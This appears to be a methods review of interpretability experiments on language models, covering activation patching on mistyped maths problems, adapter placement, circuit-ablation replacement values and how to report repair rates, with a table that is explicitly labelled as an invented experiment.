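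*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compares models on 1,200 pairs of proposals, six from each of 200 topics. Resampling whole topics made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling pairs, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. The problem is worse with fewer groups, and the nine prompts in Haseeb and Tahir's study of harmful fine-tunes are too few for a reliable interval of any kind.

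### Where a patch works and where the fault lies

Labiosa and colleagues took mathematics problems that a model solved in clean text but failed when 5% of the characters were mistyped. While the model read the mistyped version, they replaced the residual stream at one layer, a larger unit than a module, with its values from the clean version. In Qwen2.5-14B, this restored the right answer in 82.1% of failures at the best layer (layer 23) and 26.2% at the worst (the last of 48). Random noise restored 20.5%, so the last layer did little better than noise.

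Early layers have a built-in advantage in this test because a clean stream there corrects the input of every layer above. By the last layer, all the others have already processed the typos. The fault is in the text, before the first layer, so a recovery of 82.1% at layer 23 cannot mean that layer 23 caused the failure.

The researchers also checked the procedure by replacing the stream at every layer at once, which should restore nearly every answer. Phi-3.5 (100%), Llama-3-8B (90%) and Qwen2.5-14B (85%) met the required 80%. Qwen2.5-7B (67%) and Gemma-2-9B (60%) did not, and neither did Mistral, whose result varied between runs but never exceeded 65%. In a model that fails this check, a low repair rate at one layer may be due to a fault in the procedure.

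Measuring which layers the typos disturbed most gave a different answer. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, patching tended to work worst at those layers, with rank correlations of −0.88 and −0.72. The reported p-values, below 0.001, overstate the strength of this evidence because neighbouring layers behave alike. The researchers estimate that each model's layers amount to only three to five independent points, and even a perfect rank correlation among five independent points would have a p-value of about 0.017.

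In a third test, the researchers looked for which layers a lasting repair works in. They trained small LoRA adapters on about five neighbouring layers at a time to make the model cope with misspelt text. The table shows the change in accuracy on misspelt problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Layers where patching worked best | Adapter on layers 0–4 | Worst adapter | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
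| Phi-3.5 | 1–8 | −1.4 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 (layers 27–31) |
| Llama-3-8B | 1–8 | −2.5 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 (layers 27–31) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | failed the check | −0.6 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 (layers 24–27) |

Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers such diagnostics pick out are the worst places for an adapter. For patching, the table supports only the weaker claim that patching did not find a good place for one. In Phi-3.5, the most harmful adapter was just above the layers where patching worked best.

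The proposed explanation for the mismatch is plausible. A patch supplies the exact clean values for one prompt, whereas an adapter has to apply one learned change to every prompt, including those that needed no repair. Every later layer then receives the altered stream.

### Disturbed surroundings

Joint ablations have a further problem, which Geng, Zhang and colleagues studied in tests of circuits (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026). Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the signals outside it and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size and called a pair misranked if this score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts.

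The choice of replacement value made a large difference to how often the score misranked pairs. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were signals from other prompts, 6.2% when they were averages and 53.4% when they were zeros. In comparisons of the published name-completion circuit with altered versions of it, however, the score misranked 33.9% of pairs when the replacements were averages and only 3.9% when they were zeros.

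Geng and colleagues suspected that the parts they kept were reacting to unnatural inputs from the parts they had replaced. They took 100 pairs of circuits that stayed misranked on new prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals around both circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of replaced connections. They tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair and counted the pair as corrected if any selection worked. The 96% is therefore a best-of-many rate, although a successful selection also had to work on new prompts.

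Removing many heads to repair a mistake also disturbs the remaining modules. This might explain why removing ten heads from Gemma-2b did less to restore the true capital than removing three. A failed joint ablation therefore doesn't show that the removed heads played no part in the mistake, because disturbing the other modules may have cancelled the benefit of removing them.

### What a report of a repair rate should state

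The entries below describe an invented experiment on 500 questions, of which the model first got 200 wrong.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Failures counted | 200 wrong answers, from 40 question templates |
| Type of rate | One fixed head for all failures |
| Change made | Head's output replaced by its average, before the output matrix, at every token |
| Choice of head | Best of 784 on 100 failures from other templates |
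| Repaired | 36 of 200 (18%), with a 95% interval of 11–26% from resampling whole templates |
| Untouched rerun | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Random heads in the same layer | 10 of 200 on average (5%) |
| Right answers that became wrong | 12 of 300, compared with 3 of 300 in the untouched rerun |

The ablation corrects 36 wrong answers and makes 12 correct answers wrong, which raises accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. Rerunning the unmodified model corrects 8 and makes 3 wrong, which raises accuracy by 1 point. The ablation can therefore explain a gain of less than 4 points, even though the measured repair rate is 18%.
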